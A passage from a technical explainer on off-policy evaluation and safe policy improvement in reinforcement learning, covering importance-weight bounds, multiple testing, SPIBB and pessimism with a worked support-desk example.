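Another way to avoid the product is to ignore how a customer reached a situation and consider only how often each situation occurs. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*, weight every logged decision by

[d(s) / d₀(s)] × [π(a | s) / π₀(a | s)],

where d(s) and d₀(s) are the long-run shares of time that the candidate and the logging policy spend in state s. The weight has two factors regardless of the horizon.

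They illustrate the gain with states arranged in a circle. The logging policy steps clockwise with some fixed probability, and the candidate steps counterclockwise with the same probability. If that probability is 0.7, the average squared weight of a 20-step episode is about 83,000. But both policies spend equal time in every state, so d(s) / d₀(s) is always 1, and the average squared weight of a single decision is 1.76 however long the episodes last.

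The method replaces the product with three requirements. First, the state must be *Markov*, meaning that it records everything about the past that affects what happens next. If a customer's patience depends on earlier transfers that the desk does not record, two customers in the same recorded state may respond differently, and the estimate can be wrong no matter how much data there is. Guo and colleagues note that weighting whole histories avoids this problem. Second, the logging policy must have visited every state the candidate would visit.

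The third requirement is often the hardest to meet. An operator usually knows both policies' action probabilities but not how often a candidate that has never run would reach each state. Liu and colleagues estimate the ratio by searching for state weights that balance the flow into and out of every state. They check the balance with a set of test functions, and they can bound the error in the estimated value if the set includes the candidate's true value function. Nobody knows that function in advance, so an analyst has to assume the set includes it. Trajectory weighting doesn't need this assumption because it uses only the logged probabilities.

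### When the largest weights have not appeared

The calculations so far have used the policies' true probabilities. An analyst who judges accuracy from the logged weights alone can badly underestimate the uncertainty, because the records that would reveal it may be missing from the log.

Suppose the desk has logged only 1,000 tickets, and a candidate splits its tickets evenly between B and C. The candidate's true value is 0.75. B tickets have a weight of about 5 and C tickets a weight of 500. The log has a 37% chance of containing no C tickets, in which case the weighted estimate is about 0.35 with an apparent standard error of 0.04, although the true standard error is about 0.45. If the desk then logs one successful C ticket, the estimate jumps to about 0.85 and the apparent standard error to about 0.5.

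When the records count harms instead of successes, the same gap makes a candidate policy look safer than it is, as it did for actions the desk never tried.

Chatterjee and Diaconis show that the problem is general. A common practice is to trust an estimate once its variance, calculated from the sample, falls below some tolerance. They prove that for any tolerance there is a sample size, the same for every pair of distributions, at which the estimate is very likely to pass this test. The test is therefore unsound, because the amount of data required depends on how far apart the distributions are. Their bound on the sample size at which estimates pass is about 10³⁰³ for a tolerance of 0.1, so the proof matters as a point of principle.

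Their numerical example is more practical. It is equivalent to 100 successive choices between two actions, where the logging policy picks each half the time and the candidate picks one of them 70% of the time. With samples of up to a million, the calculated standard deviation stayed fairly small throughout, even where the actual error was large.

As an alternative, they propose measuring the largest weight's share of the total weight, averaged over repeated samples. A small share, such as one below 1%, suggests that the sample is large enough. This measure worked in their example, but they also describe a case where it fails. Suppose a recommender's logging policy chooses uniformly among a million items, and a candidate gives half its recommendations to one of them and spreads the other half over the whole catalogue. A log of 10,000 recommendations has a 99% chance of missing that item. Every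 logged weight is then 0.5, so the largest is a negligible share of the total, and the usual formula gives an effective size of 10,000. The true average squared weight is about 250,000, which puts the effective size at 0.04. The problem can still be detected here from the average logged weight, which is 0.5 instead of 1.

For single decisions, an operator who knows both policies can avoid this problem by calculating Σ π(a)² / π₀(a) for each logged situation and averaging the results. The sum includes every action the candidate might take, whether or not it appears in the log, so the recommender's missing item would count in full.

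This is rarely possible with long episodes, because the average squared weight of an episode depends on the situations the candidate's earlier actions would lead to, and the operator has to estimate those from the same log. Even in the simple 20-decision example, about nine-tenths of the average squared weight comes from episodes with ten or more B decisions. Only about one log in sixteen would contain such an episode, and the effective size calculated from any of the other fifteen would be several times higher than the true figure of 6.

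## How the confidence test turns thin data into rejection

A deployment gate compares a threshold with a lower confidence bound, which is the candidate's estimated value minus an allowance for error. Thin data lead to large importance weights, which lead to a large allowance, so a candidate with an excellent estimate can still have a bound far below the threshold. The size of the gap depends on the formula for the allowance.

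### Bounds and the price of large weights

In *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, Thomas and colleagues work with weighted returns: each episode's return, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, times the episode's importance weight. Let X̄ be the average of n weighted returns, s² their variance in the sample, and b the largest value that a weighted return could possibly take. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, that

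value ≥ X̄ − b × √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

The allowance depends only on b, n and δ. If one rare action has a weight of 1,000, then b is 1,000, however well the rest of the data behave, and a log four times as long only halves the allowance. The empirical Bernstein inequality also uses the spread of the data:

value ≥ X̄ − √(2s² ln(2/δ) / n) − 7b ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)).

The term with b now shrinks as 1/n instead of 1/√n, so in a long log the spread matters most. *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (2026) likewise distinguishes Hoeffding-type bounds, which depend on the worst-case weight, from Bernstein-type bounds, which depend on the average squared weight.

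Long episodes defeat both inequalities, because in principle the largest single-step weight could occur at every step, and b is then that weight multiplied by itself once per step. Thomas and colleagues remove b by truncation. They pick a cutoff c, replace every weighted return above c with c itself, and apply the Bernstein inequality to the truncated values:

value ≥ Ȳ − √(2s_Y² ln(2/δ) / n) − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)), where Yᵢ = min(Xᵢ, c).

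Reducing the largest values can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the truncated average is also a lower bound on the candidate's value. A low cutoff discards evidence of good results, while a high one brings back the penalty for a wide range of values. The guarantee requires that the cutoff, c, not depend on the data used to compute the bound, so c is chosen on one-twentieth of the log and the bound is computed on the rest. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the result a safety certificate, as opposed to a symmetric standard error. Truncation deliberately lowers the estimate, so the allowance does not apply equally in both directions.

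Thomas and colleagues compared the bounds on a simplified version of mountain car, a standard test problem in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. They simulated 100,000 episodes of up to 20 decisions. The average weighted return was 0.191 and the largest was about 316, but b was about 1.5 billion. (The two worst bounds in the table imply that figure. The paper's text gives 10^9.4, or about 2.5 billion.)

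| Method | 95% lower bound | What sets the penalty for range |
|---|---|---|
| Truncated Bernstein | 0.154 | The cutoff c, best at about 100 here |
| Anderson | 0.055 | The largest weighted return observed |
| Empirical Bernstein | −129,703 | b divided by n |
| Hoeffding | −5,831,000 | b divided by √n |

Every return lies between 0 and 1, so the last two bounds are useless. Under the empirical Bernstein inequality, reducing the range penalty to 0.1 would take more than 100 billion episodes. With a cutoff of 100, the penalty is about 0.009. Anderson's inequality uses the whole distribution of weighted returns in the sample, so it doesn't depend on b, but it applies only if a single logging policy produced all the data.

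The advertising simulation described earlier was harder in another way. Users clicked on only about 0.38% of the advertisements, so most episodes had no reward at all. The truncated bound still certified the new policy's gain with about 2 million simulated users, while Hoeffding's bound never rose above −22. Thomas and colleagues then deployed the new policy in the simulator. After another million users, the bound rose from 0.0803 to about 0.081, further above the old policy's 0.0765, which supported keeping the new one in place. (The paper prints 0.81, evidently a slip.)

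### Which of the desk's candidates pass

A simpler bound for the support desk's 10,000 tickets assumes that the error of an average follows a bell curve. The one-sided 95% bound is then the estimate minus 1.645 standard errors. The table compares this normal bound with the two classical ones for plain importance weighting on a typical log, one where the estimate equals the true value. The threshold is the baseline's value, 0.6101.

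| Candidate | True value | Hoeffding | Empirical Bernstein | Normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points moved from A to B | 0.630 | 0.593 | 0.607 | 0.618 |
| Always B | 0.700 | 0.576 | 0.622 | 0.658 |
| Always C | 0.800 | −11.4 | −0.83 | 0.335 |
| Always D | 0.950 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the normal bound, the small shift and "always B" pass. "Always C" is better than either but fails because its standard error is 0.28. The desk would need about 60,000 tickets to bring its bound up to the threshold. "Always D" has a bound of zero at any log size.

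"Always B" is a drastic change, since the desk now uses B on fewer than one ticket in ten. It still passes, because 990 logged tickets are enough to show a gain of 0.09. Under the empirical Bernstein bound, the small shift fails because its allowance of 0.023 exceeds its gain of 0.020, but "always B" passes because its allowance of 0.078 is less than its gain. A candidate passes when its gain is large relative to its error, and distance from the baseline matters only through its effect on those two numbers.

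Truncation does not help "always C". Each of its useful tickets has the same weighted reward of 1,000, so a cutoff at c multiplies the average, the spread and the range by c/1,000, and a negative bound stays negative. Truncation helped in mountain car because the largest possible weights were much larger than those that mattered.

Some rejections come from how the operator summarises the log. With plain weighting, the operator can estimate C's success rate by adding up weighted successes, or its failure rate by adding up weighted failures. C fails less often than it succeeds, so the failure total fluctuates less. On the normal approximation, the desk could certify "always C" with about 15,000 tickets by counting failures, a quarter of the number it needs by counting successes. Bourigault and Bourigault (2026), in *Coverage Cliffs in Off-Policy Quantile Certification*, study this effect in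 gates for routers, which choose the language model that answers each request. Their gate requires, for example, that at least 95% of requests stay within a cost budget. With 3,640 logged requests, the gate could deploy routers with an average quality of 0.607 when it used bounds based on over-budget requests. When it used bounds based on within-budget requests from the same logs, it almost always fell back to a reference router with a quality of 0.305. An operator who stored the within-budget totals but not the over-budget ones can still compute the better bound if the sum of the weights and the sum of their squares were also stored.

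Counting failures is only safe where overlap holds, since it would score "always D" as perfect, just as the deletion limit did.

Bourigault and Bourigault also stress that an inconclusive result does not show a policy to be unsafe. An operator can distinguish the two cases with the two-stage gate in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*. The first stage checks coverage and issues a warning or abstains if the data are inadequate. The second stage then tests the policy itself. At the support desk, "always C" would stop at the first stage, so the operator would know to collect more C tickets before giving up on C.

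### When a smaller step is easier to pass

Suppose the desk sends a random share α of its tickets to a candidate and handles the rest as before. The weight of a logged ticket under this mixture is 1 − α + αw, where w is its weight under the candidate alone. To estimate the mixture's gain over the baseline on the same tickets, subtract 1 from each weight, multiply by the reward r and average:

estimated gain = average of (1 − α + αw − 1) × r = α × average of (w − 1) × r.

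The standard error of the gain is also α times what it was for the full candidate. Write G for the full candidate's estimated gain and SE for its standard error. A strict test, which demands no loss at all, admits the mixture if

α × (G − 1.645 × SE) ≥ 0.

The sign of the left side does not depend on α, so on the same log, a 1% step toward "always C" is exactly as hard to certify as a complete switch. Hoeffding and Bernstein bounds on the gain behave the same way, because the range of the data also scales in proportion to α.

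A tolerance changes this. If the operator accepts a loss of up to τ, the condition becomes α × (G − 1.645 × SE) ≥ −τ. A candidate that fails the strict test can then have a share of up to

α = τ / (1.645 × SE − G).

For "always C", G is 0.190 and SE is 0.283, so the denominator is 0.275 and a tolerance of 0.01 admits a share of about 3.6%. For "always D", the estimated gain is −0.61, because plain weighting scores D as zero, and the allowance adds 0.008 to the denominator, so the admitted share is about 1.6%. Doubling the tolerance doubles both shares, so the operator can use it to set how much exploration to allow. More logging under the old policy would raise C's share until C passed outright at about 60,000 tickets, but D's share would stay just above 1.6%.

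A small shift can fail where a larger one passes if the gate compares the candidate with a fixed number, as the 2015 procedure does. A candidate that moves 5 percentage points from A to B has a true value of 0.6151, but its normal bound on a typical log is 0.607, so it fails against 0.6101, although the 20-point shift passes. A shift would have to be about 9 points to pass. The baseline would fail this test 95% of the time, with a typical bound of 0.602. As the shift shrinks, the gain goes to zero, but the allowance stays at about 0.008 because the estimate still includes all the random variation in the baseline's results. Measuring the gain ticket by ticket, as in the derivation above, removes that variation. With that method, a shift of any size from A to B passes on a typical log.

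In long episodes, the error grows faster than the size of the change. If a customer needs 20 decisions and the candidate changes all of them, each episode's weight is the product of 20 per-decision weights. Suppose the log has 30,000 such episodes and the return is the share of an episode's decisions that succeed. Moving 2 points from A to B at every decision gains 0.002 with an allowance of 0.0018, which narrowly passes the strict test. Moving 20 points gains 0.02 with an allowance of 0.26, which fails. Staying close to the baseline therefore helps even without a tolerance, which is one reason learning methods often search near it. Closeness does not help if the operator achieves it by assigning whole customers at random to the candidate or the baseline, because an episode's weight is again 1 − α + αw, and α cancels as before.

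### Tighter bounds that are only approximate

The truncated bound holds for any distribution of returns, which makes it cautious for most of them. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas and colleagues add two approximate alternatives. One is Student's t-test, which assumes that the average of the weighted returns is normally distributed. The other is the bootstrap, which draws 2,000 new samples from the log with replacement, computes the average for each and takes a low percentile of those averages, with a correction for skew. They call a gate "semi-safe" if it would be safe except that it relies on one reasonable but false assumption of this kind.

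On a skewed distribution resembling that of weighted returns, with samples of 20 to 2,000 and 100,000 trials, the truncated bound was never wrong, although the test allowed errors in 5% of trials. The t-test's error rate began below 5% and approached it as the samples grew, while the bootstrap's stayed near 5% throughout. Because it is so cautious, the truncated bound needs more data. On mountain car, it needed 900 episodes to certify improvements, or 400 with a more careful search for candidates, while the bootstrap could certify them from as few as 50. With the approximate methods, fewer than 0.6% of the safety decisions on mountain car were wrong, and none were wrong in the other two test problems.

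*Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) explains that bootstrap methods approximate the permitted error rate, while exact bounds cap it. In its experiments, the error rates of all the bootstrap methods could exceed 5% when they had only two episodes of data. The paper also builds bounds from learned models of the environment, and these bounds need even less data. But if the model is of the wrong kind, the bound settles on a wrong value as data are added. In the paper's test that value was too low, which only causes improvements to be missed, but it could just as easily be too high. The paper recommends exact bounds when safety needs a strict guarantee and enough data are available.

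An approximate bound can be too strict or too lenient, depending on the direction of the skew. Suppose the support desk is testing "always C" and C's true success rate is just under 0.61, so the gate should reject the policy. If the gate counts weighted successes, the normal bound admits the policy on about 2% of logs, well within the permitted 5%. A log with many successful C tickets gives a high estimate but also a large standard error, which lowers the bound. If the gate counts weighted failures, it admits the policy on about 10% of logs, because a log with only one C failure gives both a low estimated failure rate and a small standard error. Counting failures needed only a quarter of the data, but it also makes the normal approximation unsafe with so few C tickets. Bourigault and Bourigault avoid this problem by using an empirical Bernstein bound, whose range term allows for large weights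 that are missing from the log.

Self-normalised weighting can also account for rare actions that are missing from the log. Kuzborskij and colleagues argue that Bernstein-type bounds work poorly with heavy-tailed weights. Their bound for self-normalised weighting estimates the error partly by simulation. For each logged situation, it redraws actions from the known logging policy and recomputes the weights, so the simulated draws can include the missing actions.

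### Testing many candidates

An operator usually has several candidate policies, and testing them all on the same data raises the chance that a bad one passes, so the 2015 procedure sets aside part of the log for a single test. In simulations by Bourigault and Bourigault, a method that chose and certified a policy on the same data without correction had an error rate of about 10% instead of the nominal 5%. Splitting the data avoids this problem, but it needed a log 1.4 to 1.9 times as large as the one needed by a corrected method that used all the data for both choosing and certifying.

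The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, tests each of K candidates at an error rate of δ/K, which keeps the chance that any bad candidate passes below δ. The estimate for "always B" is 3.5 standard errors above the threshold on a typical log, so it would still pass if the desk tested it along with about 200 others. The estimate for the 20-point shift is only 2.7 standard errors above the threshold, so it would fail once the desk had more than 13 candidates. The amount of data a gate needs grows with the logarithm of K, so a long list requires less extra data than one might expect. When Bourigault and Bourigault increased the number of routers from 2 to 125 in one simulation, the required log grew from 15,000 to 27,000 requests.

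Holm's step-down method recovers some of the loss. It tests the candidate with the strongest evidence at δ/K, the next at δ/(K − 1), and so on, stopping at the first failure. It admits every candidate that Bonferroni's method would, and sometimes more. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *StepCOPS*, apply it to choosing among 24 language-model configurations. They use 4,000 prompts to propose a score floor for each configuration, and 2,500 fresh prompts to test whether at most 10% of its scores fall below that floor. Holm's method raised the certified floor of the chosen configuration by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale compared with Bonferroni's, and abstained in 2.4% of trials. They run every configuration on the test prompts, so coverage is not an issue. They stress that the guarantee covers the scores, which come from a jury of other models, and not human safety.

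Cho, Pop and colleagues (2025), in *SNPL*, go further by correcting only for candidates that survive a first screening, while using the full data set for both screening and testing. Normally this would be invalid, because the same luck that gets a candidate through the screening can also help it pass the test. They therefore add random noise to each candidate's lower bound and to the screening threshold. With enough noise, changing any one record barely alters the probability that a given set of candidates survives, so the set depends only weakly on chance patterns in the data. A known, modest tightening of the error rate makes up for the remaining dependence. The method then picks the candidate with the best estimate among the survivors whose corrected bounds meet every requirement, or keeps the baseline policy if there are none.

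One test of the method used a randomised trial of text-message delivery at a large technology company, with 2,949 candidate policies. A policy had to improve user retention without raising messaging costs by more than 50%. Half the users received each treatment, so every candidate had good coverage. The evidence was still weak because the effects were tiny. For some policies, the gap between the estimate and the limit was less than a hundredth of its standard error. With 12,000 observations and exact bounds, the method returned a new policy in 99.3% of runs, while data splitting and Bonferroni did so in at most 34%. None of the policies the method returned broke a limit.

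The advantage disappears when effects are easier to see. On synthetic data with larger effects and 2,500 candidates, Cho and colleagues report that their method found a new policy in 20% of runs, compared with 54% for Bonferroni. The trial also included a form of data splitting that combines a search with approximate bounds. With 500 observations or fewer, up to 44% of the policies it returned broke a limit. The nominal error rate was 10%, but that rate does not cap the share of bad policies among those that pass.

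Bourigault and Bourigault warn that running every method and accepting the candidate if any of them passes it is itself multiple testing and needs its own correction. An operator who does not know how large the effects are might be tempted to do this.

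## Learning methods that keep the new policy near the old one

The 2015 procedure allows only one test per log, so a learner that submits a policy with an excellent estimate but little data behind it wastes that test. Several learning methods account for thin data during the search, some by keeping the new policy close to the baseline everywhere and others by keeping it close only where the log has few records.

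### Searching for a policy that will pass

In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas and colleagues use a learner that predicts whether each candidate policy will pass the test. To do this, it computes a lower confidence bound from the fifth of the log used for training, adjusted for the size of the test set. The learner submits the policy with the highest estimated value among those predicted to pass. If none is predicted to pass, it submits the one with the highest predicted bound.

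This search can still fail because of luck in the training data. At the support desk, the training fifth has 2,000 tickets, of which about two went to C. Suppose C solved both. C then appears to work every time, so the learner sends it as many tickets as the test will allow. With the normal bound, that is about 31% of tickets, with the rest going to B, and the predicted bound is right at the threshold of 0.6101. On a typical test set of 8,000 tickets, C solves only 80%, the candidate's bound is about 0.57, and the gate rejects it. "Always B" would have passed with a bound of about 0.65, but the learner did not submit it.

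Thomas and colleagues reduce this kind of overfitting by searching only among mixtures of a new policy π with the initial policy π₀:

μ(a | s) = α × π(a | s) + (1 − α) × π₀(a | s).

If α is 0.5 and the initial policy takes an action 40% of the time, any mixture takes it between 20% and 70% of the time. The learner chooses α by cross-validation. It divides the training data into as many as 20 parts, searches for the best mixture using all but one part, and scores the result on the part left out. It repeats this for every part and for different values of α, keeps the α with the best average score, and runs the search once more on all the training data.

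As shown earlier, assigning a random share of customers to a candidate does not make a strict test easier to pass. The mixtures help because they give the search less room to exploit lucky records. They also reduce the error in long episodes because they mix the policies at every decision. But α is the same for every action. At α = 0.1, a mixture can send at most 10.1% of the desk's tickets to C and at most 18.9% to B, although the log has about a hundred times as much data on B.

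On mountain car, Thomas and colleagues first ran the search without mixtures. With 50 episodes, the strict truncated bound never allowed a change of policy in 100 trials. With 5,000 episodes, all three types of bound led to an optimal policy. The mixtures and cross-validation account for the drop, mentioned earlier, from 900 episodes to 400 in the data that the strict bound needed. Closeness to the initial policy was therefore useful mainly when data were scarce. (An incremental version, Daedalus, repeats the procedure as new data arrive.)

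### Copying the baseline where counts are low

*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) limits changes separately for each action in each situation. Its method, SPIBB, needs the baseline policy itself and a count threshold. ("Bootstrapping" here means falling back on the baseline, not the statistical bootstrap.) If an action has fewer records in a situation than the threshold, the new policy must take it with exactly the baseline's probability. The learner gives all the remaining probability to the action with the highest estimated value among those with enough records.

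Laroche and colleagues illustrate one such step with four actions, two of which are rare in the log.

| Action | Estimated value | Records | Baseline | SPIBB | Variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Too few | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | Enough | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | Enough | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 4 | Too few | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Action 4 has the highest estimate, but that estimate is based on too few records, so the learner keeps the action's probability at 0.2. It moves the 0.4 from action 2 to action 3, the better of the two actions whose probabilities it may change. The variant in the last column may lower the probability of a rare action but never raise it, so it also takes the 0.1 away from action 1. Laroche and colleagues have no safety proof for the variant, but it did better than the original in most of their experiments.

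At the support desk, a threshold of 20 would freeze C at 0.1% and D at zero. SPIBB would then move all of A's tickets to B, for a value of about 0.70. The resulting policy is nearly "always B", so SPIBB can move far from the baseline if the log has enough data on the new actions. A threshold of 5 would also let the learner switch to C based on ten tickets. If C really solved only half its tickets, it would still succeed on at least eight of the ten in about one log in eighteen. The learner would then adopt "always C" and lose 11 percentage points against the baseline.

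For longer episodes, SPIBB uses the log to build a model of the average reward for each action in each situation and how often that action leads to each next situation. The learner evaluates its current policy in this model, applies the step above in every situation, and repeats until the policy stops changing. An older result showed that the best policy in such a model is approximately safe if every action has enough records in every situation. But *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2020) notes that at least one action almost always has no records in some situation, even in very small tasks. SPIBB doesn't need complete data because it copies the baseline for rare actions.

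### Average runs and worst runs

Laroche and colleagues tested the method on a grid of 25 squares, where an agent must get from one corner to the opposite one. Each move goes in the intended direction 75% of the time. The reward for arriving is 1, discounted by 5% per step. The best policy was worth 0.6, equivalent to arriving after about ten steps, and the baseline was worth 0.4. In each run, they generated a log from the baseline, trained a policy with each method, and computed its true value. They did 100,000 runs for each of several log sizes between 10 and 10,000 episodes, and reported the average over all runs and over the worst 1%.

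An ordinary learner, which adopts the best policy in the estimated model, improved on the baseline on average, but it often produced terrible policies, sometimes even from very large logs. In some squares, the baseline took certain actions so rarely that a large log might contain only one or two records of them. If those happened to turn out well, the model overestimated the actions and the learner based its policy on that error.

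SPIBB stayed at or above the baseline even in the worst 1% of runs, except for slight losses with a low threshold and only ten episodes. A method that subtracts a penalty from the reward of rarely logged actions matched SPIBB's average performance but failed badly in some runs with small logs. The method of Thomas and colleagues was also nearly safe, although Laroche and colleagues ran it with a permitted error rate of 90%, which gave the best compromise in their search.

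A repeat of the experiment used logs from a policy that moved at random, while SPIBB still fell back on the same baseline. The ordinary learner became safe with 100 episodes. Since the baseline and the task were unchanged, its trouble in the first experiment came from gaps in the log. SPIBB still did better than its competitors, but it was no longer completely safe with a threshold of 10 or less and at most 20 episodes. The variant also lost its advantage over the original, because an action that was rare in the baseline's logs was probably poor, but rarity in random logs is unrelated to an action's quality.

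Staying close to the baseline helps more when the baseline is good. In a second set of experiments, Laroche and colleagues generated random tasks with 50 situations and baselines of different quality. When the baseline was only a tenth of the way from random behavior to the best policy, the ordinary learner and the penalty method beat SPIBB on small logs, both on average and in the worst runs, because almost any change was an improvement and SPIBB kept copying a bad policy. SPIBB caught up on larger logs. When the baseline was nine-tenths of the way to the best policy, only the SPIBB methods avoided serious losses in the worst 1% of runs.

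The count rule can also be used with neural networks by counting similar records, since exact situations rarely repeat. In a simulated helicopter task with 300 training runs per setting, a standard deep learning method did worse than the baseline on average and got the lowest possible score in its worst 10% of runs. SPIBB improved on the baseline's average with a threshold of at least 1, and on the baseline's worst 10% of runs with a threshold of at least 8.

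### An error budget instead of a cutoff

With a hard cutoff, an action with 19 records may be frozen while one with 21 can take over completely. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replace the cutoff with a budget ε for each situation:

Σ e(x, a) × |π(a | x) − π_b(a | x)| ≤ ε.

Here π_b is the baseline policy and e(x, a) is an error margin that shrinks with the square root of the number of records. The learner may make a large change to an action with many records or a small change to one with few.

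With one of their formulas for the margin and δ = 0.05, the margins at the support desk are about 0.034 for A, 0.10 for B and 1.0 for C. A budget of 0.1 would let the learner move at most 74 percentage points of probability from A to B, or 9.6 points from A to C. Moving to B gains 0.074 and moving to C gains 0.019, so the learner would use the budget on B. Action D gets no probability because it has no records, which makes its margin infinite.

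Nadjahi and colleagues contrast this with trust region policy optimization and proximal policy optimization, two widely used learning methods that also limit how far the policy may move, but regardless of how much data supports the change. Applied to a fixed log, a limit on distance from the original baseline would be too cautious. If the limit were instead on distance from the latest version of the policy, a series of small steps would eventually lead to the same policy the ordinary learner finds.

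On random tasks with a strong baseline, the budget method did better than SPIBB both on average and in the worst 1% of runs. But its broader guarantee is weaker. It assumes that uncertainty does not grow too quickly from one step to the next under the baseline, which an operator can't check without knowing the environment's true probabilities. Nadjahi and colleagues have no guarantee for the neural network version.

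### Thresholds in theory and in practice

How high would the count threshold have to be for a proof of safety to mean anything? The result that SPIBB extends requires every action to have, in every situation, at least

N = 8 V² / (ζ² (1 − γ)²) × ln(2 × S × A × 2^S / δ)

records. S is the number of situations, A the number of actions, V the largest possible return, ζ the tolerated loss and γ the discount factor. For the grid, S = 25, A = 4, V = 1 and γ = 0.95. With a tolerated loss of 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the fraction comes to 320,000 and the logarithm to 25.6, so N is about 8.2 million. Laroche and colleagues used thresholds such as 5, 10 and 20.

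With 100 combinations of square and move, the log would have to contain at least 820 million decisions. The largest logs in the experiment had 10,000 episodes, or about 200,000 decisions if an episode lasts 20 steps. The long horizon alone multiplies the requirement by 400. The term 2^S covers every possible pattern of error about where a move might lead. If the operator knew which four squares each move could reach, 2^4 could replace 2^25, but N would still be about 3.5 million.

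SPIBB does not need this many records for the actions it freezes, but its theorem requires even more for the other actions. The theorem bounds the new policy's loss relative to the baseline by an error term minus the improvement estimated in the learner's model. Reducing the error term to 0.1 would require a threshold of about 33 million records. With a threshold of 20, the error term is about 128, although no policy in this task can do worse than the baseline by more than 0.4.

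The theorem is correct, but it gives no useful guarantee at the thresholds people use. Although Laroche and colleagues call the algorithm provably safe, the proof supports that claim only at thresholds far above those in their experiments. The evidence for thresholds of 5 to 20 comes from those experiments, which used simulated tasks where the researchers could compute every policy's true value. An operator with one log and no simulator cannot check whether 20 is enough for a different task.

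The budget method has the same problem. For a budget ε, Nadjahi and colleagues bound the loss by ε × V / (1 − γ) for policies that look no worse than the baseline in the model. At the support desk, each ticket takes a single decision, so γ is zero and a budget of 0.1 gives an informative bound of 0.1. In their random tasks they used a budget of 2, which makes the bound at least twice the largest possible return.

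Theoretical requirements may have to be relaxed a great deal to be practical. For the method that penalizes rarely logged actions, Laroche and colleagues calculate a theoretical penalty of about 100/√N on the grid, where N is the number of records and the largest reward is 1. The penalty that worked was 0.003/√N, more than 30,000 times smaller. The safety tests for this method and for another based on worst-case models were derived from the same kind of theory and rejected every policy in the experiments.

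If people made the logged decisions, an analyst may have to estimate the baseline from how often each action appears in the log. Simão and colleagues prove that this adds another error term. On the grid with 10,000 episodes, the extra term is about 5, and reducing it to 0.1 would take about 25 million episodes. Yet in their experiments, using the estimated baseline reduced performance only slightly.

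A gate on held-out data needs far fewer records because it tests only one policy. For the support desk, the formula gives a threshold of about 4,600 tickets per action. B has only 990 tickets, so SPIBB with that threshold would leave the baseline unchanged, even though the normal and Bernstein bounds on the whole log both certify "always B". An operator can therefore choose SPIBB's threshold from experience, treat its output as a proposal, and rely on a separate held-out test for the guarantee.

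### Pessimism and coverage coefficients

SPIBB is one form of *pessimism*, the principle of judging a policy by what the data can support instead of by the best estimate of its performance. *Offline reinforcement learning*, which learns only from a fixed log, uses pessimism more generally. A simple pessimistic learner computes a lower bound on the performance of each policy it considers and chooses the policy with the highest bound.

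Suppose that, with probability 1 − δ, every policy's estimate is within a margin b(π) of its true value. Let π̂ be the policy with the highest lower bound, and π any other policy. Then

value(π̂) ≥ estimate(π̂) − b(π̂) ≥ estimate(π) − b(π) ≥ value(π) − 2 × b(π).

The first and last steps use the margins, and the middle step holds because π̂ has the highest lower bound. The final expression contains only the margin of π. Large errors in the estimates of other policies don't weaken the result, because the learner subtracts a large margin from each of those estimates. An ordinary learner picks the policy with the highest estimate, which may be highest only because of an error.

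The size of the margin depends on the *coverage coefficient*, which in its simplest form is the policy's largest importance weight. For a policy that always takes the same action, at a desk with four actions and n tickets, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of approximately

b = √(coverage coefficient × ln(8/δ) / 2n).

The table uses 10,000 tickets, δ = 0.05 and a typical log.

| Policy | Coverage coefficient | Estimate | Margin | Lower bound |
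|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 1.1 | 0.60 | 0.017 | 0.583 |
| Always B | 10.1 | 0.70 | 0.051 | 0.649 |
| Always C | 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.504 | 0.296 |
| Always D | Infinite | None | None | 0 |

The learner chooses "always B". The chosen policy is guaranteed to do nearly as well as any policy with good coverage. It can fall short of "always B" by at most 0.10. The bound on its shortfall against "always C" is about 1.0, so the guarantee is useless for that comparison. In longer episodes, the coefficient must also reflect how often each policy reaches a situation, as the state weights described earlier do.

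The policy that produced the log has a coefficient of 1, the lowest possible, so a pessimistic learner cannot do much worse than that policy, given a long enough log. As with the gate, the result depends on how well the log covers a policy, not on how close that policy is to the old one. On the log from the random experiment described earlier, each of the four policies in the table would have a coefficient of 4, and the learner would choose "always D".

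Better algorithms cannot remove the dependence on coverage. Suppose B solves 70% of tickets at each of two desks, while C solves 80% at the first and 60% at the second. The desks are otherwise identical, so only tickets handled with C can distinguish them. With ten such tickets, the rule with the lowest average error rate is to choose C after eight or more successes and B otherwise. This rule gives the wrong choice 32% of the time at the first desk and 17% at the second, an average of 24.5%. Every learner therefore chooses wrongly at least 24.5% of the time at one of the desks, and each wrong choice lowers the share of tickets solved by 10 percentage points.

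With four times as many C tickets, a difference half as large is about as hard to detect. The unavoidable loss is therefore inversely proportional to the square root of the number of C tickets, which makes it proportional to √(coverage coefficient / n). The pessimistic learner's margin shrinks at the same rate. A better method might improve the constants and logarithms, but it could not make up for having few C tickets in the log.

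Pessimism can also backfire when the margins are too wide. In Laroche and colleagues' grid experiment, a method that chose the policy with the best worst-case value learned to stay in the middle of the grid and ignore the goal. The log had the most data there, enough to establish that the middle earned nothing, whereas the route to the goal passed through squares with too little data to rule out bad outcomes. SPIBB avoids this by copying the baseline in situations with little data, so the new policy keeps heading for the goal wherever the baseline does.

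### Adding a shield

A policy that copies the baseline can also copy its unsafe actions. If the desk's current policy occasionally deletes accounts, SPIBB will preserve any rare action that causes this. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) combines SPIBB with a *shield*, a rule that blocks actions that are too likely to lead to an unsafe situation. Shields usually require a known model of the environment, but this one uses the log instead.

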